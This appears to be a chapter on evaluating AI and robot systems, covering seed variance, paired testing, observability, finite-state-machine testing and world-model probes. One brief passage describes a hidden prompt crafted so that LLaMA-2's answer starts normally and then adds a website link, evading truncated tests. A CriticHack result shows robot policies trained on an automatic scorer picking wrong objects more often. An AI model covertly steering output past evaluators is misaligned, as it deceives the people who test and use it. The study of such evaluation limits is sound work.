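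The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that use the same words in a different structure. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy across the whole category of misleading word overlap ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. A copy that only checks for shared words gets such pairs wrong, but can still do well on ordinary test sentences, where the shortcut usually works.

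McCoy and colleagues suggested that training has many equally good solutions and that the seed determines which one a copy reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues is consistent with this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes their finding that the copies that had learned sentence structure and the copies that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins, regions of low training error separated by higher error.

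D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. The researchers trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the standard test was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The standard scores did not predict which models would do well on the pixelated images, so choosing the model with the best standard score would not have helped. They found similar differences among ten versions of an eye-disease classifier when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data. They also repeated BERT's original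 training five times and found that the seed mattered there too.

A gap between two seeds on a test set doesn't always reflect a real difference between the trained models, though. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 on unlimited data from the same source, so most of the spread came from which questions were in the test. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, which means nearly all the spread came from real differences between the trained models.

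Recent work finds the same pattern in much larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to reason in Greek. Models trained with three different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores exceeded every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread of scores precisely, and the researchers put its standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

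Safety scores can also depend on the seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tunings of a small Llama model received harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Average prediction error, which developers watch during training, is a poor indicator of such differences. Its standard deviation across five training runs was only about 0.008 in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). Larger models may be somewhat less sensitive to the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) that the predictions of larger models became more similar across seeds late in training, while those of smaller models never did. The Greek results suggest that evaluators should not rely on model size to reduce seed effects after fine-tuning.

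### Giving two systems the same start

If two robots start from different positions, one may score better because its positions were easier. Pairing removes this difference by running both systems from each starting condition and comparing their results one condition at a time. The same method works for language models that answer the same questions, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

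*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used pairing to compare a new training method for robot arms with a standard one, over 2,550 runs at Stanford. The arms had three tasks: inserting a pen into a holder, placing a nut on a peg and seating a rope in two clips. The team drew sets of 50 starting positions that no policy (the network that controls the arm) had trained on. For each position, an operator placed the objects according to a diagram, and each policy ran from that placement. The policies had anonymous labels that changed at every position, so the operator could not favour one. In the final round, the new method led by 17, 5 and 8 positions out of 50 on the three tasks (34, 10 and 16 percentage points). A lead of five positions would be weak evidence alone, but the team's way of collecting training data also gave a statistically significant gain on every task when they pooled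 all rounds.

Testing the policies side by side also guards the comparison against changes in the laboratory. Ankile and colleagues cite a case from Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After an unrelated change to the lab, it succeeded in none of 8 trials from identical positions.

Starting positions can greatly affect the result. One of the Stanford policies succeeded 86 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It therefore failed about 53 per cent of the time from those positions and less than 1 per cent of the time from the rest. An evaluator who happened to test only the rest would have reported a success rate of 99 per cent.

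An earlier study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), covers 1,800 blind trials at the Toyota Research Institute, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. Operators matched each starting scene by lining up the live camera view with a stored picture. But in both this study and the Stanford one, each real-world policy came from a single training run, and both teams say their error bars leave out variation between training runs. Their careful measurements therefore apply to particular networks and don't show how much another seed, as in the five-seed example, would change the result.

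In *CriticHack* (2026), researchers trained a robot policy three times with rewards from an automatic scorer called Robometer and three times with a reward for completing the task. In matched rounds, the policies trained with Robometer went for the wrong object 24.2 per cent of the time, against 10.0 per cent for the others. In 26 rounds only the Robometer policy made this mistake, and in 9 only the other policy did, a split that would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.006). Each of the three Robometer policies also made the mistake more often than any of the other three, so one bad seed cannot explain the result.

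Repeated trials from one starting layout, like repeated runs of one seed, are not independent. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports 420 robot trials from only 28 layouts, with three trials of every policy on each layout. The researchers calculated uncertainty across layouts rather than individual trials, because trials from one layout share its difficulty.

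Starting every system from the same states makes a comparison fair, but those states may not resemble the situations a robot meets in use. In *RoboRecover* (2026), each of six policies succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time from the standard starting states of a simulated benchmark. When they had to take over partway through a task that had gone off course, the best policy succeeded 64 per cent of the time.

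### Computing resources as a setting

The memory and processing power that an agent may use are also settings. Anthropic measured their effect by running one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changing only the resource limits. The six configurations ranged from strict limits, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, to no limits.

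Success rose by six points from the tightest resource limit to the loosest. Up to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent, but success changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because the extra resources were now helping the agent solve problems. On one statistical task, some models began by installing a large collection of data-analysis packages, which used up the memory under a tight limit before the agent had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. The memory limit could therefore change which of two models scores higher.

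Anthropic does not state how many runs each configuration had, only that the six-point difference was unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.01). In a second experiment, on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Comparing one run of each configuration would not have shown an effect that small, given the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than three points on agentic coding leaderboards unless the setups are documented and matched.

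### When there are too many settings to test

This testing can require more training runs than a team can carry out. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many seeds they would need to detect a difference Δ between two training recipes, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of catching a real difference. If results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of σ, each recipe needs about 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)² seeds. With σ at 4.4 points, they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

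The objection is strongest for training seeds, since each one requires another training run, and much weaker for settings that a tester can change between runs. A team that has planned 500 runs from one starting position can usually start each run from a different position instead, which adds little more than the time it takes to move the objects.

When evaluators can test only a few settings, choosing them at random still gives a fair estimate of average performance and a rough idea of its spread, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. Five random settings have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one from the worst fifth of all settings, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 14.

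A deliberate search for hard cases finds failures faster than sampling from the whole range. Runs from the hard quarter of the Stanford policy's starting positions would fail about half the time, compared with one in seven for positions drawn from the whole range. But the failure rate in a search doesn't measure the rate in service, because the search picks hard cases on purpose. Ankile and colleagues used past failures to choose where to collect training data, and kept their evaluation positions separate partly for this reason. Some researchers compromise by using a statistical model to choose each test based on the results so far. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) uses similarities across tasks and policies to reduce the number of trials. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the model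 starts from 30 random conditions, and the researchers check its estimates against tests of the full grid. Such methods depend on performance changing fairly smoothly from one condition to the next, which is doubtful for systems that react sharply to small changes.

Testing one setting and claiming nothing about others takes the least work. This is sound for a company that ships one network with fixed settings, and the company could honestly report the 90 per cent score for the first network in the example if it named that network. The result is no use to a buyer who will retrain the network or run it with less memory.

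For most evaluations, it is best to start with a few random settings and add a search where a single failure could be serious. Even one extra seed can save a lot of work. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks building five new sets of training data to improve a disappointing score before they tried retraining with a different seed, and they now advise others to try the retraining first.

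## What inputs and outputs can and cannot reveal

An evaluator who controls a system's settings can measure how they change its results. Inferring the system's internal state from its results is harder and sometimes impossible. Engineers call a system *observable* if someone who knows how it works can determine its internal state from its inputs and outputs. They can check this exactly for simple systems. Few autonomous systems are simple enough for an exact check, but their states can stay hidden for the same reasons as those of simple systems.

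### Position and velocity

A cart rolls along a straight track at constant velocity. Its state consists of its position *p* in metres and its velocity *v* in metres per second. Each second, *p* changes by *v*.

Suppose a cart moves along a track at constant velocity and a sensor reports only its position. If the sensor reads 3 metres at the start and 5 metres a second later, the evaluator can work out that the cart is moving at 2 metres per second, although nothing measured the velocity. If the sensor is a speedometer instead, it reads 2 metres per second whether the cart started at 3 metres or at 300. The evaluator can then work out how far the cart has travelled but not where it started, and neither a longer run nor a more accurate speedometer will help. The evaluator could work out the starting position if the system also recorded when the cart passed a marker at a known point on the track.

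The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability for linear systems, in which every new value is a weighted sum of the old ones. Write the state as a column *x* of *n* numbers. One matrix, *A*, gives the state a step later, *Ax*, and another, *C*, gives the sensor reading, *Cx*. Successive readings are then *Cx*, *CAx*, *CA*²*x* and so on. Now stack the matrices that multiply *x*:

*C*, *CA*, *CA*², …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹

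The system is observable exactly when this stack has rank *n*, meaning *n* of its rows are linearly independent. Readings after the *n*th add nothing, because their rows are linear combinations of earlier ones. For the cart, *n* is 2 and the rows of *A* are (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| Sensor | *C* | *CA* | Rank | What the evaluator can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | Position and velocity |
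| Velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | Velocity only |

If someone pushes the cart with a known force, the evaluator can calculate the effect on the readings and subtract it, so the push doesn't change what the evaluator can learn from them. The same is true of every linear system. But in a machine that jumps between separate states, what the evaluator can learn can depend heavily on the choice of input.

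### A starting state that no single test can find

Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, trace the theory of such machines to a 1956 paper by the mathematician Edward Moore on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments. Moore showed that every state of a machine can behave differently from every other, and yet no experiment on one copy of the machine is sure to find the state it started in. Three states are enough to show why:

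| Current state | After input 0 | After input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outputs 0, stays in A | Outputs 1, stays in A |
| B | Outputs 0, moves to A | Outputs 0, moves to C |
| C | Outputs 1, moves to B | Outputs 0, stays in C |

The tester has this table but does not know the machine's current state. If only two states are possible, one input is enough to tell them apart. Input 1 separates A from B, input 0 separates B from C, and either input separates A from C.

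If the machine could have started in any of the three states and in fact started in B, no sequence of inputs can prove it. A first input of 0 produces output 0 and leaves the machine in A, whether it started in A or B. A first input of 1 produces output 0 and leaves the machine in C, whether it started in B or C. Later inputs cannot reveal which of the two states it started in, because the machine is now in the same state either way. A first output of 1 would prove that the machine started in C (after input 0) or in A (after input 1).

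*Undecidability everywhere?* describes a similar machine with three inputs. Each input checks whether the machine is in one state and leaves it in that state whatever the answer. The paper calls this effect "computational complementarity", by analogy with quantum physics, where measuring one property can disturb another.

### Copies and resets

If the tester has two copies of the machine in the same unknown state, the problem disappears. The tester gives input 0 to one copy and input 1 to the other, and each starting state produces a different pair of outputs:

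| Starting state | Output from the copy given 0 | Output from the copy given 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

The copies must have the same state as well as the same design. Two warehouse robots with the same software are not suitable if they hold different maps and have been running for different lengths of time.

A reset can replace the second copy when the evaluator wants to identify the machine's initial state. Lee and Yannakakis define a reset as an input that takes the machine from any state to one fixed initial state. The evaluator can reset the machine, apply 0, reset it again and apply 1. But a reset erases the machine's previous state. Restarting the Patriot battery at Dhahran would have erased the clock error that an investigator needed to find. To study the state of a system in service, an evaluator needs a saved copy of its memory that can be loaded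 repeatedly.

An evaluator can often test software repeatedly from the same state. For example, they can copy a language-model agent's conversation and files, then send a different message to each copy, as long as no relevant data is stored only on a company's server. A robot is harder to restore, because the evaluator also has to put back everything it moved.

Resets have drawbacks too. In *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine*, Hierons warns that they can make testing more expensive and less effective, and looks for tests that use as few as possible. For example, tests that started a new session each time would have missed the bug in Claude Code's idle sessions.

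### Finding the final state instead

Often the evaluator only needs to know the machine's current state, so that the next test can begin from a known state. A *homing sequence* is a series of inputs whose outputs reveal the final state. In the three-state machine, a single input is enough. After input 0, an output of 0 means the machine is now in A, and an output of 1 means it is in B. The merging of A and B still hides the starting state, but the evaluator doesn't need to know it for this purpose.

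Two 0 inputs in a row put this machine in state A wherever it started, so the tester knows its final state without looking at the outputs. Sandberg (2005), in *Homing and Synchronizing Sequences*, calls such an input sequence a synchronizing sequence and gives an example from factories. A part arrives at a robot in an unknown orientation, and two walls turn it the right way, without a sensor, by squeezing it from a series of directions.

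Some machines have no synchronizing sequence, but every machine in which no two states are equivalent has a homing sequence. Two states are equivalent if every series of inputs produces the same outputs from both. To build a homing sequence, the tester picks two states that the outputs so far have not separated, applies inputs that separate them, and repeats until no such pair remains. For a machine with *n* states, the sequence needs at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs if the tester chooses the pairs well, and some machines need that many.

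Some machines, including the three-state machine, have no *distinguishing sequence*, a sequence of inputs whose outputs reveal the starting state. When one exists, the difficulty depends on whether the tester fixes all the inputs in advance or chooses each one after seeing the previous output. Lee and Yannakakis (1994), in *Testing finite-state machines*, proved that for some machines the shortest fixed sequence is exponentially long, and that deciding whether a machine has a fixed sequence is PSPACE-complete. A fast method for a PSPACE-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is far easier when the tester chooses inputs along the way. The figures below are for a machine with *n* states and *d* possible inputs, and come from Sandberg and from Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization,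 and Games*. Those that begin with "about" leave out constant factors.

| Goal | Number of inputs | Computing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, inputs fixed in advance | Can be exponential in *n* | Deciding if a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete |
| Starting state, inputs chosen along the way | About *n*² at most, if a test exists | About *dn* log *n* to decide, *dn*² to construct |
| Final state | At most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | About *n*³ + *dn*² to construct |

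A tester who chooses each input based on the outputs so far only has to avoid merging states that are still possible. A fixed sequence has to do this for every group of states that any output might leave. Adapting to the outputs does not help with the three-state machine, because the first input already merges states the tester needs to tell apart.

### Noise and chance

A system with noisy sensors can pass the rank test and still be unobservable in practice. Suppose the cart's speedometer has a slight fault and reads *v* + 0.001*p*. The readings now depend on position, so the rank is 2 and perfect readings would reveal both position and speed. But if each reading has a typical error of one centimetre per second, two readings a second apart locate the starting position only to within about 14 kilometres. Waiting 1,000 seconds between readings would reduce this to about 22 metres, if the cart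 kept exactly the same speed throughout.

When outputs are sometimes wrong, a tester can repeat the test if they can return the system to the same state. Suppose one output in ten from the three-state machine is wrong. The tester can restore the saved state five times, apply the same input each time and accept the majority answer, which will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Without the saved state, the second attempt would start from whatever state the machine was in after the first.

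Random changes of state are a greater obstacle. *Distinguishing Tests for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Machines* (Alur, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) proves that for such machines it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a tester can identify the starting state by choosing each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The computing time must therefore grow exponentially in the worst case. Identifying the final state can be easier. *Adaptive Homing is in P* (Kushik and Yevtushenko, 2015) shows that if the current state, input and output together determine the next state, a polynomial-time method can construct a homing test, which identifies the final state, whenever one exists. The tester again has to choose inputs during the test, because a fixed homing sequence may be exponentially long.

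### Learning and missing resets

Lee and Yannakakis assume that the machine does not change during the experiment and that some path leads from every state to every other. A system that learns from its tests breaks both assumptions. If an agent writes a note in its memory file during one test, the evaluator runs the next test on an agent that has the note. We can treat the note as part of the internal state, but the evaluator may have no input that returns the agent to a state without it. The evaluator can restore a saved copy before each test or turn learning off. With learning off, however, the results describe a different system from the one people will use.

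Yannakakis points out that without a reliable reset, a tester may be unable to verify a machine's initial state, even with a complete diagram of its states. The tester can still check that the machine follows the diagram and know its state at the end of the test, but the test is longer. For a machine with *n* states, the known bound on the test's length grows by more than a factor of *n*.

Tools that infer an unknown machine's states from its behaviour differ in how they establish its current state. The method in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) requires a reliable reset before every query. *Active Inference of Extended Finite State Machine Models with Registers and Guards* (2026) instead applies a homing sequence repeatedly and uses the responses to recognise which state the machine is in.

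### Too many states

A machine with 20 yes-or-no flags has 1,048,576 states. In the worst case, a homing sequence for it needs about 550 billion inputs, which would take 17 years at 1,000 inputs a second. Many machines need far fewer, but Lee and Yannakakis say that even communications protocols typically have hundreds of thousands of states once testers count their variables. Full tests are infeasible, so testers usually settle for exercising each transition in the design at least once.

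So far the tester has had a complete table of the machine's states. A tester without one can miss a state even in a small machine. A lock with ten buttons and a six-digit code needs only seven states, but a tester who does not know the code may have to try a million combinations to reach the unlocked state.

No finite set of tests can certify an unknown machine without further assumptions. Vaandrager and Melse's *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) explains that if the longest test has *N* inputs, the machine could behave correctly for *N* inputs and differently afterwards. Testers therefore usually assume a limit on the number of states. If the real machine may have *k* more states than its design, the length of the tests can grow exponentially with *k*, and one forgotten flag can double the number of states. The paper proposes assuming instead that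 every extra state lies within a few inputs of a situation the tester already knows how to reach. It proves that two established ways of generating tests catch every fault under this assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for many ordinary programming errors, but it would not have covered the Patriot, whose serious tracking error appeared about 720,000 clock ticks after a restart.

When testers sample cases at random, the limit on what they can learn depends on how rare the dangerous state is in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a bound that applies to the earlier example of a car with a fault that appears once in 100,000 simulator draws but once in 100 city trips. Suppose the tester makes 10,000 simulator draws, and the car is equally likely to be safe or to have the fault. The failure rate in the city is then either 0 or 1 per cent,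 and any method of estimating it will be off by at least 0.23 percentage points on average.

Srivastava also calculates how many samples are enough for an evaluator who can read the hidden variable. But that evaluator is also allowed to sample cases from real use, and the black-box tester is not. Anyone who can observe and score real trips could estimate the failure rate from the outcomes alone, so comparing the two does not show how much internal access adds.

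### What carries over to modern systems

The rank condition applies to linear systems with known matrices, and the bounds on test length apply to machines with a known table of states. Nobody has such a table for a driverless car or a language model, so using these formulas to plan a test of either would only be an analogy. The arguments behind Moore's result still apply, because they do not depend on the machine's size or how it works. If two internal states give the same outputs for every series of inputs, no black-box test can tell them apart. A test can also destroy the information it was meant to find. If an evaluator messages an idle agent after 30 minutes to see how it responds, the message ends the idle period, and the same session can no longer show how the agent would have responded after an hour.

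The theory treats two states with identical outputs as the same state. An evaluator, however, can establish only that the outputs match on the inputs tried, and the next software update may make the two states behave differently. For example, if every trial happened to include a shadow, a car that brakes for shadows would pass for one that brakes for pedestrians. A regulator has good reason to care about that difference before a trial exposes it.

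The theory applies quite directly to language models. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's state as the text in its context window, the recent text that it can read. An evaluator who can see all of this text knows the state. Even if the opening text is hidden, the evaluator knows the state once the model has written enough to fill the window. This result does not hold if a system prompt hidden from the user stays in the window.

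Liu and colleagues tested two small models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with 100 different hidden prompts, each a single token (a word or part of a word). Up to 35 per cent of the hidden prompts for GPT-2, and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2, led to the same output. In a further test on GPT-2, a user prompt designed to expose the differences cut the largest group of hidden prompts with the same output to 1 per cent, so the choice of input mattered a great deal. The researchers also made a hidden prompt that left the beginning of LLaMA-2's answer unchanged and then added a link to a website, which a test that stopped before the link would have missed.

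We can infer little from the percentages about current products, whose system prompts can run to many pages. An evaluator needs the text the model received, which may differ from the text on the user's screen. During Claude Code's March fault, for example, the harness deleted the model's earlier reasoning before each request. Even with all of the text and the model's weights, an evaluator can only recompute the network's internal activity, and the theory does not explain what that activity means.

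Lee and Yannakakis describe a form of internal access called a *status message*, which makes the machine output its current state without changing it. A reliable status message makes testing far easier, because the tester only has to follow a path through every transition and read the state at each step. The logs of a modern system can serve the same purpose if they are accurate and if writing them does not alter the system's behaviour.

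### Deciding whether a black-box test is enough

An evaluator can work through these questions before choosing a test:

1. Is the question only about behaviour? A black-box test can show whether a car brakes for a pedestrian in given conditions. If the question is why it brakes, continue.
2. Which internal states would give different answers to the question, and can any available input make their outputs differ? For a car, moving the shadow away from the pedestrian might do it, and tests of learned world models rely on similar contrasts. If no input will do, internal access is necessary.
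3. Does the question concern the state before the test or the state at the end? Knowing the final state is enough to begin another test, but not to explain an accident.
4. Would the first input destroy information that a later one needs? If so, the evaluator needs several copies in the same state or a way to restore it. If neither is available, the state has to be read from inside before the test begins.
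5. Does the restored system really match the original? Running one test several times from the saved state will reveal large differences. The evaluator should also look for files, memory and server data that the saved copy leaves out.
6. How many repetitions does the noise require? If the number is beyond the budget, a direct reading of the state may be cheaper.
7. Will the system learn during the test? If it will, restore it before each trial, or limit the conclusion to the version with learning turned off.
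8. What does the conclusion assume about states the test never reached? If one of them could cause serious harm, and nothing in the design rules it out, passing the test is not enough. The evaluator then needs access to the code, the logs or the network itself.

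## Testing a world model through behaviour

A warehouse robot can reach the same shelf by many routes. If its model of the building is accurate, the route it took should not affect where it can go next, and an evaluator can check this without inspecting its internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests based on this idea. The *same-state test*, which the paper calls sequence compression, takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the system allows the same continuations after both. The *different-state test*, which the paper calls sequence distinction, takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the allowed continuations differ as they should.

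In Moore's thought experiments, the experimenter tries to find the state of the machine under test. Here the world has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the evaluator already knows which state it is in. The evaluator tests whether the system's outputs fit that state.

### Why legal moves prove little

A simpler test, which checks only whether the system's next move is legal, can give a high score to a system with no world model. Vafa and colleagues show this with a stacking game based on Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A program that picks a column at random holds no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of states.

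Longer continuations can expose such a program if the tester chooses them well. For one pair of boards in the paper, four moves are enough, because the fourth is legal on one board but overfills a column on the other. But about 8.8 × 10²⁷ series of 29 moves are legal on both boards, so none of them would distinguish the boards.

The tests therefore concentrate on the point where two states part. For states *q*₁ and *q*₂, the *boundary* is the set of continuations that are legal from *q*₁ and become illegal from *q*₂ only at the last move. The evaluator compares this true boundary with the one implied by the model's outputs, and calculates two scores:

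- *Recall* is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the history leading to *q*₁ and rejects after the history leading to *q*₂.
- *Precision* is the share of the model's own boundary that really is legal from *q*₁ and illegal from *q*₂.

The random program accepts every continuation after every history, so its recall is 0.

When two histories lead to the same state, the same continuations are valid after both. Any continuation that the model accepts after one and rejects after the other is therefore an error, and a single error gives the pair a score of 0. This scoring is severe because even a low error rate can make many pairs fail. If a tester tried 30 continuations on each pair, and each had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of a mismatch, about half the pairs would fail.

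### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on a street map. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed the origin, the destination and the turns, written as compass directions. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn.

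They made three sets of routes. The first contained 2.9 million shortest paths. The second contained 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, which they calculated after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks that ended at the destination. The network for the first set had 89 million parameters, and the networks for the other two sets had 1.5 billion each.

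By the usual measures, all three did very well. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. A probe, a small model that reads a chosen fact from a network's internal activity, could usually find the taxi's position. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds position | Same-state score | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
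|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores for legal turns are rounded, so a few turns may still be illegal. If one turn in 1,000 is illegal, about 9 per cent of 99-turn rides will contain at least one.

The low recall of the shortest-path networks may be partly due to their training. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave each step a probability above 1 per cent. Even with a perfect map, a network trained on shortest paths should give wasteful turns almost no probability, and the test would then count those legal turns as rejected. This matters less for the same-state test, because both histories end at the same intersection with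 the same destination, so the same turns are wasteful after both.

The researchers also tried to draw a map that would explain the random-walk network's routes. The resulting map included streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. For comparison, they took correct routes and randomly relabelled turns at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

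### Forcing detours

A driver with a good map can cope with a closed road. To test this, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' turns with randomly chosen legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination within the limit of 100 directions. The share of valid routes fell as follows:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
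| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The fall to 69 per cent is worse than it looks. The shortest-path training rides averaged roughly 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 68 per cent of such rides would have no detour. If the test rides were of similar length, a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail.

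Detours were harder when the researchers forced the legal turn that the network rated lowest instead of a random one. With these detours at the 75 per cent rate, the random-walk network completed only 51 per cent of rides.

They found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed immediately when forced to make unusual moves, while one trained on randomly generated games did well. Good players rarely make bad moves, so championship games cover a narrower range of positions.

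Language models from 2024 and earlier also did poorly on a seating puzzle with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a same-state score of only 0.21. These models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

### What newer models do

Longer training improves the taxi results considerably. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data, compared with one in the original study. They also tried three other training objectives. NextLat trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Multi-token prediction (MTP) and joint multi-token prediction (JTP) train it to predict several turns ahead.

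| Training objective | Same-state score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 0.65 | 97.0% | 85% |
| MTP | 0.64 | 98.1% | 95% |
| JTP | 0.32 | 97.1% | 87% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 98.7% | 95% |

The same-state score is a poor guide to how well these networks handle detours, so an evaluator who cares about closed roads should test for them directly. JTP had half the score of ordinary training but handled detours slightly better, and MTP matched NextLat on detours despite a lower score.

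*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks trained on shortest paths have improved too, with better same-state scores and better results when 1 per cent of turns are detours. The study did not test the higher detour rates at which the original shortest-path networks failed.

The original conclusion about the random-walk network also needs correcting. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the 1.5-billion-parameter network. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from its internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited that activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, the network's next turn was usually correct for the new location.

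The network failed because it sometimes misidentified the taxi's position. Its internal signal for the current intersection was weak when the ride was already long and the destination was still far away. A similar signal for another intersection could then override it and produce a turn that was legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Such situations (at least 60 turns taken and at least 20 to go) made up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution but 5.4 per cent of one test.

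Beckmann and colleagues then repeated the same-state test on 146 pairs of histories. The network failed on 94 pairs, but in all 146 its internal activity gave the correct intersection after both histories. They then kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The same-state score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the internal activity still gave the correct intersection after both histories in 99.8 per cent of cases. The test therefore measured the difficulty of the rest of the ride as well as how well the network tracked its position. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the score on the standard test from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate with the hardest detours from 63 to 72 per cent.

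For the shortest-path networks, the original conclusion still holds. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in one network and 17 per cent in the other. These results are compatible with the earlier probe's 91 per cent or more, because that figure averages over moments in rides and so counts busy intersections many times, while the newer figures count each intersection once. The methods for reading position also differed.

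A passenger is equally lost whether the car has a bad map or has lost its place on a good one, but the two faults need different repairs. Training on more long rides might fix a network that loses its place, while one with a bad map probably needs training on more varied routes.

### New tasks and the force of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond detours, which change only the route, by changing the task. In its method, called an *inductive bias probe*, the evaluator gives a trained network a small amount of data for a new task and observes how it generalises. A network that relies on the true state of the world should generalise in a way consistent with that state. Unlike the probes described earlier, this one does not read internal activity.

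For a game such as Othello, the evaluator labels each board position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tunes the network on a few labelled games, and has it predict the labels for other games. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label, even though a board missing from the training data has no correct label. The evaluator repeats this with many random labellings and calculates how often the predictions agree for the same board and how often they differ for different boards. Both measures are necessary, because a network that labels everything 0 would get a perfect score on the first.

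A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks tended to group different boards that had the same legal next moves. One of them, fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

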